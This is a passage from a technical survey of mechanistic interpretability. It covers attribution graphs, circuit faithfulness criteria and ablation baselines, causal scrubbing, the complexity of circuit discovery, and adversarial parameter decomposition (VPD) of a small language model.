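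In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text. They trained a separate transcoder for each of the model's 34 layers and grouped the latents by hand. Latents that responded both to how something looks and to what it means appeared only from about layer 20. The graph for a picture of Mars contained latents for space shuttles, although the picture showed none. The graphs also suggested that the model miscounts the fingers on a six-fingered hand because latents for hands strongly activate the ones for "five", while the visual latents for "6" stay weak.

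One intervention started with a picture of Mars and the words "This is the planet". Suppressing the Mars latents and activating those found for a picture of Earth changed the later latents and the output to Earth. All the interventions were run on the model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, so the result confirms that the graph describes this replacement model but does not test whether the original works the same way.

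### What the graphs leave out

An error term has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path cannot be traced back past it. Sometimes error terms make up most of what the graph shows. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling and capitalization of a request for malware, Haiku refused it, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not find what had triggered the refusal latents. This is a serious gap for safety work, where unusual inputs are often the ones that matter.

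Because attention is frozen, the graph also cannot show why a head attended to a token, only what it copied from it. When Haiku was given a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it answered "(B)". The graph linked this answer to latents active on option B, but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

The graphs also include only active latents, but an output can depend on a latent being inactive. Haiku has latents for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and latents for well-known people suppress them. To explain why Haiku invents a fact about someone, a researcher has to know why the "can't answer" latents were off, but an ordinary graph omits them. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about known and unknown names, which requires already suspecting that such latents exist.

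Grouping latents by hand compensates for latents that are too narrow, but it makes results hard to apply to other prompts. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent active on all of them. They found none, and the latents became narrower as the CLT grew. A group called "say during" would therefore contain different latents on different prompts.

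The labels can also be wrong. Researchers can check them thoroughly in arithmetic by running every sum of two numbers below 100 and seeing exactly when a latent is active. Ameisen and colleagues had labelled one latent "the sum ends in 5" based on samples of text, but the full set of sums showed that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be more common for latents about refusal or harm, where nobody can test every case.

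In the same arithmetic circuit, Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum on one route and working out the last digit on another. When the researchers suppressed the latents for "ends in 6", the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the rough size and added 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The interventions suggest that the two routes are separate, as in the graph, but the graph did not predict the exact answer.

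### Influence and computation

Bushnaq and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which would apply even if every latent and label were right. An attribution graph gives only the size of each influence on one prompt. In their view, explaining it is different from explaining a *computational graph*, which would also specify the function each part computes from its inputs.

Suppose part of a network receives two inputs, p and q, which are both 1 on the traced prompt. It might compute ReLU(p + q − 1) or p × q. Both functions output 1 on this prompt, and a slight increase in either input raises both outputs by the same amount. An attribution graph based on these rates of change would be identical for the two functions. But if p were 2 and q were 0, the first function would output 1 and the second 0, so someone with only the graph could not predict the output.

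The objection applies differently to transcoders, because researchers know what function each latent computes but the original network may reach the same output in another way. Bushnaq and colleagues draw their graphs between pieces of the original weights, with the original neurons in between, so they must work out what those neurons do with their inputs. They have not yet done this and describe their explanations as incomplete for that reason.

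They also warn that rates of change can misjudge how much a part matters. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens with scores of 10 and 0. Softmax gives the first token 99.995% of the attention, and changing its score slightly makes almost no difference. Multiplying the rate of change by the score of 10 gives an estimated influence of about 0.0005. But setting that score to 0, the same as the other token's, would cut the first token's share to 50%, so the estimate is about a thousand times too small. Anthropic's graphs avoid this particular error only by freezing attention, which leaves the influence out entirely.

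Bushnaq and colleagues still consider attribution graphs useful as a basic picture of how information moves through a network. They have begun to study how their pieces of the weights combine at individual neurons. So far, the combinations look simpler than in the worst case, which the researchers find encouraging but far from conclusive.

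## When a circuit is faithful to the network

Researchers have to decide which parts of a network belong in a circuit before they ask what each part computes. They usually do this by removing parts of the network and checking whether it still performs the task. The result depends on which parts they remove together and what they replace them with.

### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that names two people and then repeats one of the names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Over 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

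They worked backwards from the output. At each step, they replaced what a head sent along one path with its value on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and looked for heads where this changed the lead. They ended up with 26 attention heads, which mainly do the following:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. At the last token, "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) pick up this signal and reduce the attention that later heads pay to "John".
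3. "Name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The circuit also contains negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads limit the model's loss when its prediction is wrong.

The account led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on spotting repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. With a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" added in the middle, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also did not explain the MLP layers, which the model needs for the task.

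### Four criteria

Four criteria are common for judging a circuit:

- *Sufficiency*: the model still does the task when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit.
- *Necessity*: the model fails when they ablate the circuit and keep everything else.
- *Completeness*: the circuit contains every part the model uses for the task. Wang and colleagues test this by removing the same parts of the circuit from both the circuit and the full model. Whichever parts they choose, the two should still perform alike.
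- *Minimality*: the circuit has no superfluous parts. For each part, there should be some set of other parts whose removal makes that part matter a good deal.

Papers on circuits usually use "faithfulness" to mean sufficiency, which concerns only the output. A mechanistically faithful explanation also has to reproduce how the network computes that output.

The indirect-object circuit achieved 87% of the full model's lead, and every head made a difference of at least 1% in at least one minimality test. Completeness was harder to check because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Removing random subsets, or whole groups of similar heads, affected the circuit and the model about equally. But a search for the worst subsets found one whose removal left a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, nearly as large as the original lead.

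Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit that left out the negative heads and some others. Its lead was within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. But even removing random subsets of heads from both the circuit and the model showed that the circuit was incomplete. Choosing between the two circuits by their leads alone would therefore have selected the worse account of the model.

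A circuit can also fail to be minimal. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examined several published circuits and found two that approximated the model about as well with 20% of their edges removed.

### What to put in place of a missing part

Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated head's output with its average over sentences containing three different names. Every sentence in the task itself repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would still have contained the information that a name was repeated, and the heads that detect this could have looked unnecessary.

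A small example shows how much the baseline matters. A part might output 4 on half of a task's sentences and 6 on the other half, but average 1 over all training text. A later part might check whether this output is at least 3, or calculate its distance from 5. Each calculation gives the same result for 4 as for 6, so the difference between them is irrelevant on this task.

| Value inserted | At least 3? | Distance from 5 |
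|---|---|---|
| Original (4 or 6) | yes | 1 |
| Zero | no | 5 |
| Mean over the task (5) | yes | 0 |
| Mean over all training text (1) | no | 4 |
| Value from a random task sentence (4 or 6) | yes | 1 |

Only the last method, *resampling*, leaves both results unchanged. *Causal Scrubbing*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends resampling for this kind of reason. When researchers say that a part doesn't matter, they usually mean that its value carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network could do without it.

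Replacing the value with zero or with its average over all training text can still be useful. The model may recognise this kind of sentence by the value being near 5, which these baselines would reveal and resampling within the task would hide. In a discussion of *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, one participant summarised this as "the ablation determines the task". Another pointed out that resampling pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. For example, a name mover's output taken from a sentence about Tom raises the score of "Tom". *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the model's performance with the best it could achieve if the part's value carried no information about the input.

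*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* re-examined the indirect-object circuit and two others, and found that their scores were highly sensitive to such details. The 87% figure therefore depends on both the circuit and how it was tested. Gao's group used a stricter test for its sparse circuits, averaging over all training text.

### Cancellation and backup

Even with a fixed baseline, the criteria can give the wrong answer. In one simple case, three parts contribute 5, 2 and −2 to an output of 5, and ablation sets a part to zero. Removing both small terms leaves the output at 5. Removing only the 2 lowers it to 3, and removing only the −2 raises it to 7.

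In another case, either of two parts is enough to produce an output of 1. Removing one changes nothing, but removing both reduces the output to 0. The criteria give these verdicts:

| Proposed circuit | Sufficient | Necessary | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 alone | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 5, 2 and −2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| One of the two alternatives | yes | no | no | yes |
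| Both alternatives | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The sufficiency test goes wrong when terms cancel, because it lets the researcher drop both small terms together. Wang and colleagues' completeness test does not correct this mistake, because it removes only parts inside the proposed circuit. The mistake could matter a good deal if the 2 and the −2 depend on different features of the input, because they may stop cancelling on other text. To catch the mistake, the researcher has to remove the supposedly unimportant parts in every combination, as Bushnaq and colleagues require for pieces of the weights.

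When either of two parts can produce the output alone, testing parts one at a time misses both, because removing either one leaves the output unchanged. Searching for the smallest sufficient circuit does slightly better, but keeps only one of them. A completeness test reveals the omission, because when the kept part is removed from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit outputs 0 while the model still outputs 1.

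Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, suggest another way to find alternatives. Most methods start from a normal run and insert values from an altered input. Chen and colleagues also do the reverse, starting from the altered input and restoring normal values. Restoring either alternative brings the behaviour back, so this finds both. They combine the two methods because the usual one finds parts that work only together, which the reverse one misses. In their experiments, alternatives typically connected backup paths for the same function. Their analysis also covers parts whose effects add up, but it assumes that removing any one of them weakens the result, so it doesn't fit the −2.

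When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers from GPT-2 small, the correct name's logit lead over the subject's name fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. The researchers added the eight most influential of these heads to the circuit as "backup name movers". Before the removal, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, while others copied both names or favoured the subject.

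This self-repair is harder to find than a simple pair of alternatives because some of the heads change what they do once the name movers are removed. A researcher who only watches the intact model has little reason to include these heads in the circuit, and arguably doesn't need them to explain an ordinary run, but they are essential for predicting what happens when someone edits the model. Wang and colleagues suspect that self-repair results from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't depend too heavily on any one part.

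### Causal scrubbing

Ablating everything outside a circuit leaves the parts inside it unchanged, so it doesn't test whether a researcher has described those parts correctly. Redwood Research designed *causal scrubbing* to test these descriptions. The researcher first states a hypothesis about what each part represents. The method then replaces each part's activation with its activation on another input, chosen at random from those on which the part should represent the same thing if the hypothesis is correct. Parts that the researcher considers unimportant can take their activations from any input. If performance changes, something in the hypothesis is wrong.

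In Redwood Research's example, a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D computes whether either is. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activation on one input should work equally well on the other. The method couldn't swap B's activations between these inputs, because the second number is 6 in one and 0 in the other. If the network also uses the exact size of the first number, swapping in A's activation for 8 would damage the network's performance and expose the mistake, but ordinary ablation outside the circuit would miss it. The method works backwards from the output and draws new inputs along the way, so a single run mixes activations from many inputs.

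Leo Gao calls full causal scrubbing stricter than the test his group used, but Redwood Research acknowledges that it does not eliminate every wrong hypothesis. It checks only whether a part responds in the same way to inputs that should be equivalent under the hypothesis. It can also miss parts that cancel each other out. When several parts that are unimportant under the hypothesis feed into the same later part, the method takes all their values from one random input. If two of them always cancel, they will still cancel after the replacement, so a hypothesis in which neither matters would pass.

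### Many circuits in one network

Passing a test is better evidence for a circuit if few other circuits pass it too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for other circuits that pass, using a network small enough to try every circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These calculations have different intermediate steps but always give the same answer.

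Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that matched their activations, giving some 45,500 explanations in total, most of them incompatible with one another. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not produce a unique explanation either. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 places where the network's responses to interventions matched one of them perfectly.

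Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one explanation. Training on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

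These results show that a circuit isn't necessarily the network's mechanism just because it gives the right outputs and its neurons have a consistent reading. Other tests might leave fewer candidates, though. The 85 circuits only had to pass a test of sufficiency, and some may contain neurons they don't need, although Méloux and colleagues say that preferring the simplest explanation would still leave more than one. In another toy network, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* found several circuits with perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only one with the highest score for completeness. Large language models may also behave differently from networks with a few neurons. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with any of several explanations that agree on the cases that matter.

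### How hard it is to find a circuit

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (ICLR 2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham asked how quickly any algorithm could find good circuits. One problem they studied is to take an MLP and a single input, and find a circuit of at most a given number of neurons that produces the same output as the full network. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed circuit can be checked quickly, but no algorithm can find one quickly in every case unless the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. Requiring the circuit to work on all possible inputs makes the problem harder still, since even checking a proposed circuit could mean considering every input. Limiting the network's depth or accepting a circuit close to the smallest size doesn't remove the difficulty.

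A weaker but achievable goal is to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which Adolfi and colleagues define as a sufficient circuit with at least one neuron known to be necessary to it. For a single input, one could remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. The resulting circuit is sufficient and needs that neuron, but it may contain many others that it doesn't need. Some automatic methods work similarly, which helps explain why their circuits often have unnecessary parts.

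The proofs cover the worst case, so trained networks may still have some structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests there is no such structure. They also found that checking for backup is practical within a small group of parts. With ten parts, there are only 1,023 combinations to remove.

### How the methods rank

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a workshop's comparison of circuit-finding methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a standard set of tests. The tests cover indirect objects, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, on models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. For each method, the benchmark keeps between 0.1% and 50% of the connections between attention heads and MLP layers and replaces the rest with their values on an altered prompt. The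 circuit's score is its preference for the right answer divided by the full model's, after subtracting from both the preference that remains when every connection is replaced.

The *distance* score measures how far this ratio is from 1 across the different sizes, so 0 is best. The *performance* score adds up the ratio itself, and higher is better. On the indirect-object task, the results were:

| Method | Distance, GPT-2 | Distance, Qwen 2.5 | Performance, GPT-2 | Performance, Qwen 2.5 |
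|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections | 0.75 | 0.72 | not reported | not reported |
| Rates of change at one point | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| Rates averaged between original and altered inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Filtering out unstable connections | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

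Averaging four methods gave the best performance scores in the three cases where its team submitted it, including one tie. The filtering method, which drops connections whose estimated effect changes sign between samples of the data, did especially well on distance. But on multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, its distance was 0.45, worse than the 0.09 for the simplest method in the table. More recently, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaced the rates of change with RelP, a different attribution rule, and reported that it worked well for connections in Llama 3.1.

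A performance score above 1 means that, at some sizes, the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. For example, dropping the −2 from 5 + 2 − 2 raises the output from 5 to 7. Methods can therefore score higher by leaving out parts that lower the output for the right answer, such as negative name movers. Arad and colleagues consider distance the better measure for explaining the model. Even a perfect distance score would not show that a circuit is complete, because a circuit with only one of two alternatives could achieve it.

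The indirect-object task has another weakness as a test for AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent that already knows the published answer can name the right heads without finding them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads as published results, though it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

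## Decomposing the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights into pieces and trains those pieces so that, on any input, most of them can be removed without changing the network's output. It therefore uses removal to find the network's parts, whereas researchers usually choose the parts first and then remove some of them to test a circuit.

A network's weights make up one long list of numbers, and there are endless ways to write that list as a sum of other lists. Parameter decomposition looks for a sum with three properties:

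- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- The network needs only a few of them on any one input.
- Each piece is simple.

Goodfire's *Paper Summary*, a plain-language account of the newest version, illustrates this with the example of a model whose weights encode that Paris is the capital of France. On a prompt that has nothing to do with Paris, removing that fact from the weights should not make the model any worse.

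Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, also writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces. But it uses only the matrix itself, and it gives at most 768 pieces for a matrix with 768 rows. Parameter decomposition allows more pieces than rows or columns, so it can separate mechanisms that share dimensions through superposition. It also chooses the pieces by their effect on the network's final output, so it accounts for the later nonlinear layers.

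### Three versions of the method

Braun and colleagues published the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in early 2025. Each piece had as many parameters as the whole network. For each input, the method used gradients to estimate how much each piece mattered, kept the k pieces with the highest estimates, and trained them to reproduce the network's output without the others.

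*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three faults in this approach. It needs far too much memory, because splitting a network with 28 million weights into 10,000 pieces would mean storing 280 billion numbers. It works only within a narrow range of settings, including the right k, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. It also uses rates of change to estimate each part's importance, and these estimates can be badly wrong.

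The stochastic method replaces the full-size pieces with *subcomponents*, each a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix. For a 768 by 3,072 matrix, each subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. The method also no longer uses k or the rates of change. It trains a small auxiliary network to estimate how much each subcomponent matters on each input, then checks the estimates by removing random amounts of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents. It recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy networks from the earlier paper, and in two harder ones where the attribution-based method had failed.

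Random removal was too weak a check for language models. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition this way, they could still find combinations of "unimportant" pieces whose removal made the model's predictions worse than random. Random sampling is unlikely to find such combinations, so their 2026 method, *adversarial parameter decomposition*, searches for them during training. They abbreviate it to VPD because "APD" already referred to the attribution-based method.

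| Method | How it decides which pieces an input needs | Faults it repaired | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based, early 2025 | The k highest estimates from rates of change | – | Toy networks |
| Stochastic, mid-2025 | Trained estimates, checked by random removal | Memory use, choice of k, unreliable estimates | Toy networks |
| VPD, 2026 | Trained estimates, checked by random and worst-case removal | Harmful combinations that random removal misses, and pieces that merge unrelated mechanisms | A language model with 67 million parameters |

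### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix W as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ + Δ

Each uᵢ and vᵢ is a vector, and uᵢvᵢᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row a and column b is entry a of uᵢ times entry b of vᵢ. Given an activation x, the subcomponent uᵢvᵢᵀ outputs (vᵢ · x)uᵢ. Its output therefore depends on x only through the number vᵢ · x, and always lies along the direction uᵢ. The matrix Δ is the original weight matrix minus the sum of the subcomponents, so including it makes the sum exact. Training pushes Δ towards zero.

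For every token, a separate network called the *causal importance function* gives each subcomponent a value gᵢ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that removing the subcomponent would change the model's output, and 0 means that removing any amount of it would not. In the stochastic method, each subcomponent had its own tiny network, whose only input was the number vᵢ · x. VPD uses one transformer that receives the activations entering every decomposed matrix, at all positions in the text. Going by its published dimensions, this transformer has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Researchers can use the subcomponents without interpreting this transformer, but it adds a lot to an explanation that is meant to be short.

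To check the importance values, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a *mask*:

mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ) · rᵢ

where rᵢ can be any number from 0 to 1. If gᵢ is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays. If gᵢ is 0, the mask equals rᵢ, so the subcomponent can be fully present, absent or anything in between. With gᵢ = 0.4 and rᵢ = 0.5, the mask is 0.7. The masked matrix is

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + mₙuₙvₙᵀ + m₀Δ

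where Δ always counts as unimportant, so m₀ can also be anything from 0 to 1. Ideally, the model's output should stay the same for every possible choice of the r values.

The training loss has five terms, shown here with the coefficients that Bushnaq and colleagues used:

loss = 0.5 · A + 0.5 · S + 0.0002 · I + 0.0001 · F + 10⁷ · P

- A, *adversarial reconstruction*, measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the original's when an optimiser has chosen the r values to make the difference as large as it can. The measure is the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions.
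- S, *stochastic reconstruction*, is the same measure with random r values.
- I, *importance minimality*, adds up gᵢᵖ over all subcomponents, averaged over tokens. It keeps the number of important subcomponents low.
- F, *frequency minimality*, adds up gᵢᵖ · log₂(1 + sᵢ), where sᵢ is the total of gᵢᵖ over all tokens in the batch. It penalises subcomponents that are important on many tokens.
- P is the average squared entry of Δ.

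The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, a subcomponent with an importance of 0.1 receives a penalty of only 0.01, which makes the early stages easier to optimise. At p = 0.4, the penalty is about 0.4, so by the end of training, many slightly important subcomponents add up to a large penalty.

The frequency penalty, F, is included because two unrelated mechanisms can add up to a single rank-one matrix. If one reads along v₁, the other reads along v₂, and both write along u, then uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ. Suppose each mechanism matters on four tokens in a batch, with no overlap. The importance penalty is the same whether the two are merged or separate, because the total is eight either way. The frequency penalty is 8 × log₂ 9, or about 25, for one merged subcomponent, and 2 × 4 × log₂ 5, or about 19, for two separate ones. Training therefore favours separating them. In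 some of their decompositions, the researchers had noticed subcomponents that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether v · x was strongly positive or strongly negative.

### Why any combination must be removable

Without the masks, a decomposition could satisfy the other conditions and still be meaningless. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with a lookup table that has one invented piece for each training input. Each piece makes the network give the right output on its input when every other piece is removed. A final piece equals the original weights minus all the invented pieces and is treated as unimportant on every input. The pieces sum to the original weights, and only one is important on each training input. Yet someone could construct the invented pieces without looking inside the network, and they would fail on new inputs.

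A layer with three inputs and three outputs shows the same problem in numbers. Suppose it copies its input, so its weight matrix is the 3×3 identity: ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let J be the 3×3 matrix of all ones, and let E₁, E₂ and E₃ each contain a single 1, in the first, second and third place on the diagonal. The identity equals

J/3 − J/3 + E₁ + E₂ + E₃

This gives five rank-one pieces, counting −J/3 as one. If the training data are (1,0,0), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) and (1,1,1), one piece is enough for each input. For example, E₁ alone copies (1,0,0), and J/3 alone copies (1,1,1). The decomposition therefore looks perfect if the only test is to remove all the unimportant pieces together. The table shows what happens on (1,1,1) with other combinations of pieces.

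| Pieces left in | Output on (1,1,1) |
|---|---|
| J/3 | (1,1,1) |
| J/3 and −J/3 | (0,0,0) |
| J/3, E₁, E₂ and E₃ | (2,2,2) |
| All five | (1,1,1) |

J/3 is supposed to be the only important piece on this input, but leaving in the three single-entry pieces doubles the output. To pass the stricter test, all five pieces would have to count as important, because each contributes to the output. The same rule makes three pieces important on each of the other three inputs, so the average number of important pieces per input rises from 1 to 3.5. The natural decomposition into E₁, E₂ and E₃ averages 1.5, so the artificial decomposition has the lower average only under the weaker test.

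A transcoder could go wrong on this same data by treating (1,1,1) as a special case. Removing pieces in every combination exposes the mistake without new data.

The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If E₁ explains the output on (1,0,0), and E₁, E₂ and E₃ explain it on (1,1,1), then a network containing all three works on both inputs. The artificial decomposition explains the same two outputs with E₁ and J/3, but a network containing both turns (1,0,0) into (1⅓, ⅓, ⅓) instead of (1,0,0). Without the requirement, a researcher could explain thousands of prompts one at a time and still be unable to combine the explanations into an account of the network.

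It should also prevent feature splitting. In the layer that rotates a plane, for example, two rank-one pieces are enough for the whole rotation. If a decomposition had a separate piece for each point on the curve, the masks would leave in many of the wrong pieces, and the output would be too large and point in the wrong direction.

When two parts cancel, as the 2 and −2 did in the earlier example, VPD has to mark both as important because removing either one changes the output. If either of two parts can produce the output alone, VPD only has to mark one as important, since keeping or removing the other then doesn't change the output. The parts marked as important are therefore enough to produce the output on that input, but they may omit a backup that matters once someone edits the network.

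An unrestricted search for harmful combinations would be too strict. Suppose there are 100 unused circuits, half of which add 0.01 to an output while the other half subtract 0.01. Together they cancel, but removing only the negative ones raises the output by 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want such accidental noise to make all 100 circuits count as important. When they evaluate a decomposition, they make the optimiser use the same r values for every passage in a batch, so that it cannot tailor them to one passage. During training, they keep one set of r values from batch to batch and update it three times per step, which takes less compute than starting again each time.

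### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents. By the end of training, 9,972 were alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. About 205 of these, or 2%, had nonzero importance at a typical position in the text. The second layer had only 848 live subcomponents, while the first and last each had about 3,500 or more.

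How much of the model these pieces capture depends on which ones are kept. The original model has a loss of 2.71 (lower is better). All the other rows leave out Δ.

| Subcomponents left in | Loss |
|---|---|
| All | 2.72 |
| Random amounts of the unimportant ones | 2.84 |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 |
| All, each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 |
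| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The sum of the pieces is therefore very close to the original weights. Keeping only the important pieces raises the loss from 2.84 to 2.94, so the "unimportant" pieces together still do something useful. The increase is small, but it represents a larger drop in performance than it appears to, because the original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The OpenAI autoencoder for GPT-4 recovered a similar share, 10%, while replacing activations at only one point. VPD's result looks good beside this, but the two models are too different for a close comparison.

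VPD could easily score better on some of these measures. The researchers report that it reaches almost the original loss when its training loss includes the case where only the important pieces are kept. They left that case out because a decomposition can satisfy it by cheating, as the lookup table does.

To test for feature splitting, the researchers also trained VPD with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (using a different cutoff, at least one activation per million tokens), and sparsity and accuracy hardly changed. When they enlarged transcoders trained on the same model from about 4,000 latents to 32,000, nearly all the extra latents came into use. They report the same stable count for VPD or its stochastic predecessor in every model they have decomposed, including toy networks with known mechanisms. This is good evidence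 that dictionary size matters much less for VPD than for transcoders.

The subcomponents are also fairly easy to interpret. In an *intruder test*, a language model receives several texts on which a subcomponent is active and one on which it isn't, and has to pick out the odd one. VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders when the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1, but much worse without this cutoff. They consider the cutoff fair because dropping such values hardly affects the loss.

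Their comparison of accuracy with transcoders is harder to interpret. They replaced all four MLP layers at once and measured the increase in loss at different levels of sparsity. It isn't obvious how to measure sparsity, because one VPD piece belongs to a single matrix, while one latent in a cross-layer transcoder can write to several layers. They used three measures, which were active units per module, active units per MLP output and total active parameters. On all three, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did at the same sparsity.

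However, VPD's training objective used the model's final output, which is close to what the comparison measured, while the transcoders' objective was to match each layer's output separately. When the researchers matched the objectives, VPD's clear advantage disappeared. Transcoders trained on the final output did well on that objective but less well on others, and their latents were harder to interpret than VPD's pieces. This suggests that a transcoder can match VPD on accuracy or on interpretability, depending on how it is trained, while VPD did reasonably well on both. VPD's developers ran this comparison themselves, on one small model.

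VPD also divides attention weights into pieces, which ordinary transcoders do not do. The researchers used one of VPD's pieces to edit the model's behaviour by hand.

### Where the decomposition fails

VPD's most serious weakness concerns the property that sets it apart. The researchers used an optimiser to search for harmful combinations of unimportant pieces in a batch of 128 passages, and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original's.

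| Steps of search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most about 11 from the original. At 320 steps, the masked model is far worse than this uniform model. It gives high probability to the wrong tokens, even though every piece marked as fully important is still in place.

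The accidental noise that makes a perfect score undesirable does not easily explain this result, because the optimiser had to use the same r values across all 128 passages and so could not rely on noise peculiar to one of them. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is possible, but they have not settled how much is enough. They suggest asking which removals people would actually want to make. Someone who erases a model's knowledge of biology, for instance, needs it to behave normally on other subjects, and is unlikely to hit the one combination that an optimiser took 320 steps to find. This argument is reasonable for many edits, but it is less reassuring for the larger aim of combining local explanations into an account of the whole network, because nobody knows which combinations that would involve.

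An example from the same model shows that passing the stricter test can take many more subcomponents. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 55%. The researchers found 14 subcomponents that produce this prediction with everything else removed. Removing just two of them, both in the MLP layers, from the full model lowers the probability to 5%. But the prediction fails completely when an optimiser chooses which of the other subcomponents to leave in. The researchers needed 162 subcomponents for a set selected to withstand such a search when predicting the same bracket after "< u". This larger set is closer to a full explanation than the 14 that give the main route, but it is much harder to read.

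It is also unclear whether VPD measures the right kind of simplicity. A rank-one piece is a simple matrix, but one in an MLP layer can write to all 3,072 neurons, and each neuron's response depends on what the other pieces have written there. A short list of simple matrices can therefore still describe a complicated computation. The frequency penalty fixes one known case in which rank is misleading, and Bushnaq and colleagues expect there may be others. They found the penalty's exact form largely by trial and error.

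Many mechanisms should also need more than one rank-one subcomponent, or subcomponents in several matrices. The researchers developed a method to group subcomponents by how often they are important together, but they did not tune it carefully and rarely used the groups. The method compares importance values only at the same position in the text, so it can miss mechanisms in attention layers that work across positions.

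Finally, the method has worked well only on small models. The importance penalty and both learning rates (for the decomposition and for the adversarial search) usually need a lot of tuning for each new model. A penalty that is too strong ruins the reconstruction, and one that is too weak leaves too many pieces active. The stochastic method was meant to fix this sensitivity to settings, among other faults, but some of it remains.

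### Transcoders as parameter decomposition

In September 2026, Cao and colleagues argued that the way to reach larger models is to give up some of VPD's requirements. They start from a general formula for the output of one weight matrix:

ŷ = gate₁ · (v₁ · x)u₁ + gate₂ · (v₂ · x)u₂ + …

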